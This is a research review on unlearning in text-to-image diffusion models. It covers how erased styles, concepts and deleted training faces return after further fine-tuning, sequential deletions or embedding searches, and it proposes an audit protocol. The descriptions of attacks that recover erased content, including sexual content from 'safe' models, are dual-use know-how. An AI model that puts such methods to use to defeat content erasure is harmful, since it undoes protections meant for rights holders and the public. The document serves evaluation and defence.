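$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in D_r}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\big\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in D'_u}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\big\|^2$$

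$D_r$ contains the kept pictures with their own prompts, $D'_u$ contains the new pairs, and $\beta$ balances the two. In the Van Gogh experiment, the model learned to produce abstract pictures for Van Gogh prompts. Both parts of the loss can be low at the same time, so further training on ordinary pictures is less likely to move the weights back.

The table shows the highest share of Van Gogh pictures reached during 10,000 steps of DiMRA, for unlearning runs of different lengths. A picture counts if Van Gogh is among the classifier's top three guesses, a lenient rule.

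| Method | 1,000 unlearning steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| Scissorhands | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, after 20,000 unlearning steps with DiMUM, airplanes and automobiles each came back in at most about 3% of pictures under the attack, but cats came back in 25%. Doubling the number of steps brought the peak for cats below 6%.

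DiMUM withstood further training on other pictures, the attack it was designed to resist. Yuan and colleagues didn't train the defended model on Van Gogh's paintings or search for a new word that brings the style back. DiMUM trains the model to respond differently to the old prompts, so the style might still be recoverable in another way, as it was with the concept-erasure methods of 2023.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a defence after the erasure. They pick concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls, marbles and eggs for a golf ball, and record the activity these produce in each layer. From this they find the layer's main directions of activity and build a matrix $P$ that projects onto them. Then they train the erased model for another 100 steps, removing those directions from every update:

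$$\nabla L\;\leftarrow\;\nabla L-(\nabla L)\,P$$

Aladawi and colleagues tested the defence, which takes about six minutes, with the same sort of ten-stage sequence as George and colleagues. Without it, Van Gogh's style revived at the sixth stage after erasure with the full version of Erased Stable Diffusion, and peaked at 71.4%. The defence prevented the revival, although the style's peak of 28.6% was only just below the 30% threshold. It delayed the revival of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth when it used pearls and eggs as concepts, but only to the second when it used other sports balls.

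The defence can't repair a failed erasure. In this study, the model still generated golf balls 80% of the time after UCE, before any attack, and the defence made no difference. The figure in *The Illusion of Unlearning* was 1%, and Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings.

They also write that the projection guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. This doesn't follow from their algorithm, which applies the projection only to the developer's own 100 steps. Someone who downloads the model can train it without the projection, as the golf ball example shows. Meta-Unlearning, a defence that simulates such attacks during training, kept golf balls from returning but did not stop Van Gogh's style from returning, and it took about two hours.

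### Deletions that undo earlier ones

A developer who receives deletion requests one at a time changes the weights with each request. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this brings back images the model had already forgotten, in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*. They took a diffusion model trained on 30,000 celebrity faces and removed 300 of them one after another. They excluded all 300 from the retained images from the start, so no later step trained the model to keep a removed face.

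To check a face $a_i$, they added noise to it up to step 250 of the diffusion process and had the model remove the noise. If the result had an SSCD of at least 0.7 to the original, they counted the face as memorised. They ran this check on the model $\theta_i$, right after the face's own deletion, and on the model $\theta_K$, after all $K$ deletions. With $s_i$ for the SSCD score, the reappearance rate is

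$$\frac{\text{number of faces with } s_i(\theta_i)<0.7 \text{ and } s_i(\theta_K)\ge 0.7}{\text{number of faces with } s_i(\theta_i)<0.7}$$

The table gives averages over three training runs. SISS subtracts the face's share of the training loss, and ReTrack redirects the face's denoising towards similar faces. FU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and Prompt-Free trains the model towards an edited version of the face. LASTING is Kim and colleagues' own method.

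| Method | Reappeared after 50 deletions | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 | FID after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 49.8% | 28.3 |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 26.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 135.0 |
| FU | 0.7% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 33.4 |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 24.7% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 21.9 |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 23.1 |

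ReTrack looked almost as stable as SISS for the first 100 deletions, so a short test would have missed the problem. Some averages also hide large differences between runs. FU's rate was 56% in one run and about 1% in the other two.

Many faces came back for a while and then disappeared again. In one run with SISS, 23% of the forgotten faces were above the threshold at some later point, but only 10% were at the end. With ReTrack, 65% were above it at some point. A developer who publishes a new version after every request could therefore release one that reproduces a deleted face.

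Kim and colleagues looked for a warning sign that is present right after a deletion. Their idea is that unlearning may make the exact face hard to denoise but leave a nearly identical picture easy. They let $L_i(\delta)$ be the model's average denoising error on the face after a small change $\delta$, search for the change that lowers the error most, and calculate

$$R_i=\frac{L_i(0)-L_i(\hat\delta)}{L_i(0)},\qquad |\hat\delta|\le 4/255 \text{ for every colour value}$$

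They call this recovery accessibility. If the error falls from 0.010 on the exact face to 0.006 on its easiest neighbour, for example, the value is 0.4. Faces that later reappeared tended to have higher values. When a face that returned within the next 30 deletions was compared with one that didn't, the returning face had the higher value 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the measure is a useful but far from reliable warning that a face will return.

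LASTING applies this idea during unlearning. At every training step, it makes eight small adjustments to the face to find a neighbour that the model still denoises well, then uses SISS to forget that neighbour instead of the exact face. The neighbour has to be easy to denoise. In a run with 200 deletions, the reappearance rate was 5.5% with SISS alone and 2.5% with LASTING, but it rose to 23.7% with a random neighbour and 37.2% with the hardest one.

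A very low SSCD score right after unlearning is a poor predictor of whether the forgetting will last. LASTING takes about 16 minutes per face, compared with four for SISS, so Kim and colleagues also ran SISS with roughly the same computing time. The extra training cut the average SSCD right after deletion from 0.28 to 0.07, but 31% of the faces had returned after 300 deletions, compared with 10% in the ordinary SISS run.

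It is less certain that the generator ever memorised these faces in the stricter sense of being able to reproduce them from noise alone. Kim and colleagues chose 300 consecutive files from the dataset rather than faces the model was known to copy, and the noisy picture they gave the model still contained much of the face. A model trained without a face might also restore it well enough to pass 0.7, but they had no retrained model for comparison. Some faces could therefore have reappeared because the model regained its general ability to denoise faces, which unlearning had damaged. When they added noise up to step 350, which hides more of the face, the rate fell from 60% to 17% for EraseDiff, from 37% to 6% for FU and from 57% to 31% for ReTrack, but changed little for SISS and LASTING.

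Their test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoids most of this doubt. They removed 30 images that the model was known to copy, and checked each one by generating pictures from pure noise with its original caption and a modified one. A case counted as forgotten only if none of 16 pictures was a copy. After all 30 deletions, copies had returned in 22% of the forgotten cases with SISS, 31% with EraseDiff, 7% with ReTrack and 6% with LASTING. Nobody had retrained the model on those images or searched for a special input, so a customer with the right caption could have received a copy of an image that the developer had already tested and counted as forgotten.

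## How to test an unlearned generator for copying and reconstruction

A developer who checks an unlearned generator only with the original captions can miss images that a different attack would recover. Standard test software doesn't close this gap. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) is a public library and leaderboard with twelve unlearning techniques and nine measures, all for concepts such as nudity. Xuan and Li's benchmark gives the attacker both models and the forgotten pictures, but for text-to-image models it counts an attack as successful when a classifier recognises the forgotten class. Neither can show whether a particular photograph is still in the model.

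An auditor could build a better test by combining separately published methods, although nobody appears to have run all of them on one model. The auditor would need the developer to provide the original generator, the unlearned one and the forgotten images.

### Choosing the forgotten images

The forgotten images should be images the original generator can reproduce. If it never memorised an image, failing to recover that image after unlearning is no evidence that unlearning worked. *You Don't Need All That Attention* keeps only images the original model reproduces with an SSCD score above 0.7, because averaging over mildly memorised images can give "a false sense of safety". It also reports exact copies and template copies separately, because template copies proved harder to suppress.

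The number of pictures generated per caption affects which images count as memorised. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts an image as memorised if any of 20 generated pictures scores above 0.7, whereas Kowalczuk and colleagues generate ten. If a model copies an image in 5% of its pictures, the chance of at least one copy is 64% with 20 pictures and 40% with ten. The auditor should therefore generate the same number before and after unlearning.

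The developer should delete some ordinary images along with the memorised ones, because real deletion requests probably contain both. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested unlearned classifiers and language models and found that strongly memorised examples were harder to remove when mixed with ordinary ones. They suspect that averaging over both kinds of example makes each update too weak for the memorised ones.

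### Comparing with images the generator never saw

For each forgotten image, the auditor needs at least one control image that was never in the training data but has a similar subject, caption and amount of detail. Photographs taken after the developer collected the training data are the safest choice. Running every attack on the controls gives the false-positive rate, which is how often an attack "recovers" an image the model can't have stored.

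If the control images are unusually hard for the model to draw, the test will underestimate its false-positive rate. DoRI needs about 500 steps to reproduce an ordinary photograph, but only about 200 to reproduce a picture that Stable Diffusion generated from an ordinary caption, even though that picture was never a training image.

Results for template copies show why this control rate is necessary. After Kowalczuk and colleagues repaired Stable Diffusion by adversarial training, DoRI still reproduced the foreground of 7% of the template-memorised images. It did the same for 7% of images that the original model had not memorised, so this result does not show that the repair failed. The 35% recovered after NeMo's pruning is far above the control rate.

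An auditor also needs to know that the test can detect a failure. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that recognise the same person across different cameras. To check their audit, they deliberately kept training on some of the people they were supposed to delete. The developer of an image generator could similarly leave a few images out of the unlearning without telling the auditor which ones.

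### Comparing with a retrained reference

Control images show how often an attack succeeds when the generator has not stored the image. Comparing the unlearned generator with a retrained reference shows whether it behaves as if it had never trained on the forgotten images. Naderloui and colleagues call this efficacy and distinguish it from privacy leakage, where someone with only the unlearned model can tell a deleted example from one that was never in the training data.

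To measure leakage, they train many stand-in models, some that learned and then unlearned an example $z$ and others that never saw it. If the audited model gives the output $o$ on $z$, they calculate

$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{p(o\mid z\text{ learned, then unlearned})}{p(o\mid z\text{ never seen})}$$

A high value suggests that $z$ is one of the deleted examples, but this attack only infers membership and does not reconstruct $z$. Against one unlearning method based on gradient ascent, it identified at least 20% of the examples deleted from CIFAR classifiers while wrongly flagging 1% of the unseen ones.

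One retrained model is not enough, because two retrained models will also differ from each other. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, give a formal standard that takes this into account. For every set $S$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned weights in }S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained weights in }S]+\zeta$$

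and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are both zero, unlearning is exact. No auditor can check every set of weights, but several retrained models would show how much variation is normal.

Retraining Stable Diffusion several times would be far too expensive for most auditors. A cheaper option is to plant memorised images by fine-tuning. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on 200 images repeated 200 times each, alongside 120,000 images that appear once. Repeating such fine-tuning without the planted images would give a reference model. However, those 200 images came from LAION, which was used to train Stable Diffusion originally, so an auditor should plant new photographs instead. Planted images may also be easier to remove than images learned in the original training.

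### Fixing the attacks and their budgets

The auditor should decide how many queries to run before seeing any results. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) attacked three models meant to be unable to draw sexual content. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for all three. With 10,000 queries, it was 8% for Erased Stable Diffusion, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE, which steers sampling without changing the weights. The rates were still rising, so a developer could have reported almost any of these results by choosing when to stop.

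A very long search can produce false recoveries. After 1,000 steps, DoRI reproduced all 100 ordinary photographs that Kowalczuk and colleagues tried. Their limit of 50 steps is reasonable for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For another generator, the auditor could test a separate group of images that the generator never trained on, and set the limit at the longest search that "recovers" no more than 1% of them.

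The auditor should also choose the attacks in advance. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of membership attack can change which of two unlearning methods looks closer to retraining. The table lists one attack for each kind of access, along with the claim that a successful attack would support.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Claim supported by a recovered image |
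|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Original and reworded captions, many starting noises | A customer can still get the image |
| Unlearned weights and the image | 50-step embedding search | The weights can still produce the image |
| Unlearned weights, but not the image | Sampling from many captions and keeping repeated outputs | An outsider can reconstruct the image |
| Unlearned weights and other pictures | Further training, then the original captions | The forgetting does not last |
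| Both checkpoints, but not the image | Extrapolation between their predictions | Deletion helps expose the image, if the old checkpoint alone reveals less |
| A clone | The attacks above that need only one model | The clone inherited the image |

In a blind attack, one person should hold the forgotten images while another runs the attack and submits a fixed number of candidate pictures. The first person then compares the candidates with both the forgotten images and images the generator never trained on. Without a fixed number, the attacker could submit so many pictures that some would match by chance.

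The test includes further training because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, unlearning should hold for nearby weights as well as the released weights. In a simple version of this check, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired model on other images and then measured a memorisation rate of 3%.

### Testing a clone

To test whether a copy inherits the forgotten images, the auditor collects pictures from the unlearned generator and trains a new model on them, starting from random weights. The auditor should first search the collected pictures for forgotten images that have already leaked. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) describes a similar small-scale procedure, in which a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 generates its student's training pictures.

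The auditor should also clone the original generator, using the same prompts and the same number of pictures. If that clone doesn't reproduce the memorised images either, their absence from the unlearned generator's clone is no evidence that unlearning protected them.

The clone should be scored on both its FID to the generator it copies, which measures accuracy extraction, and the number of forgotten images it reproduces. One score can improve while the other worsens. Jiang and Zou's student models always copied less than their teachers, but their FID was better than the teacher's only when the teacher's memorisation was moderate, and worse when it was heavy. If a clone has a poor FID and reproduces no forgotten images, it may have learned too little for the test to be informative.

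### Scoring the results

Consider an invented example. An auditor runs the 50-step search on 100 forgotten images and 100 similar images that the generator never trained on. The search reproduces 40 of the forgotten images with an SSCD above 0.7, but only 3 of the others. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, the difference and its 95% margin are

$$(0.40-0.03)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{100}+\frac{0.03\times0.97}{100}}\approx0.37\pm0.10$$

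So the generator still holds a large share of the forgotten images, although about three of the 40 recoveries would probably have happened anyway. The false-positive rate is uncertain, since 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%. Photographs from outside the training data are plentiful, so an auditor who wants to report results at a 1% false-positive rate should use at least a thousand.

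Suppose the same search also recovers 10 of the forgotten images from a retrained reference, perhaps because near-copies remained in its training data. The unlearned generator then exceeds the reference by 30 images. This excess is the failure of unlearning in the strict sense, but photographers who want their pictures gone have reason to care about all 40 recovered images.

Now suppose that the developer repairs the generator and the search recovers 0 of the 100 images. If the true recovery rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no recoveries would be $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when

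$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx0.03$$

If an auditor tries to recover 100 images and recovers none, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 images with no recoveries. The limit applies to other images of the same kind, assuming the tested images are a fair sample of them, but not to stronger attacks.

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante calculate an upper limit on how often a concept returns across a region of text embeddings around its name. Their limits were 16.2% higher on average than the usual attack success rates. Part of that gap is expected, because an upper limit should be higher than an estimate. Their guarantee depends on which region they choose and how they sample from it, and nobody has applied it to single photographs.

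The auditor should keep the SSCD threshold at 0.7 throughout but publish every image's score so that others can apply a different threshold. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2025) proposes a modified SSCD measure that uses a normalised distance. Template copies need separate scores for the foreground and background.

The report should also list any images that the unlearning method couldn't handle. Kowalczuk and colleagues couldn't prepare 9 of their 112 images for SISS, so those nine stayed in the model. If DoRI recovered all nine, the recovery rate for the images that SISS processed was about 34%, not the published 39%.

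Averages can hide a few fully exposed images. In another invented example, 97 forgotten images have an SSCD of 0.10 and the other three have 0.95. The average is only 0.13, although the generator still copies three photographs almost exactly. Chen, Gao and colleagues observed this problem in their deliberately flawed models. The average score did not detect the failure when 2% of the people who should have been deleted were still in the training data, only when 5% were. But when they ranked all 676 people individually in the 2% case, the 14 who remained were all in the top 15. The ReTrack results on Stable Diffusion are difficult to check for such cases because, as Leghettas and Püschel note, ReTrack's developers published averages over the 48 images without individual scores.

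### The shortage of test images

Most work on memorised images depends on a list of 500 captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Webster published in 2023. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) still uses it. Developers have had years to tune their methods on these images, so an auditor would do well to plant some that nobody has seen.

The list is also less useful than its length suggests. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), many of the captions produce degraded or unrelated pictures. Webster labelled 86 captions as reproducing their own training image, 30 as reproducing a different one and 219 as reproducing only a template. Some links to the original images no longer work, and without the original an auditor can't calculate an SSCD score. A newer list has 3,000 captions for early versions of Stable Diffusion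 but doesn't separate exact copies from templates.

Newer generators have even fewer known cases of copying. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) planted 51 images in SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, because verified examples were scarce. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Webster's list has 219 captions, but only four are labeled as producing exact copies. If an attack recovered none of those four images after unlearning, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.
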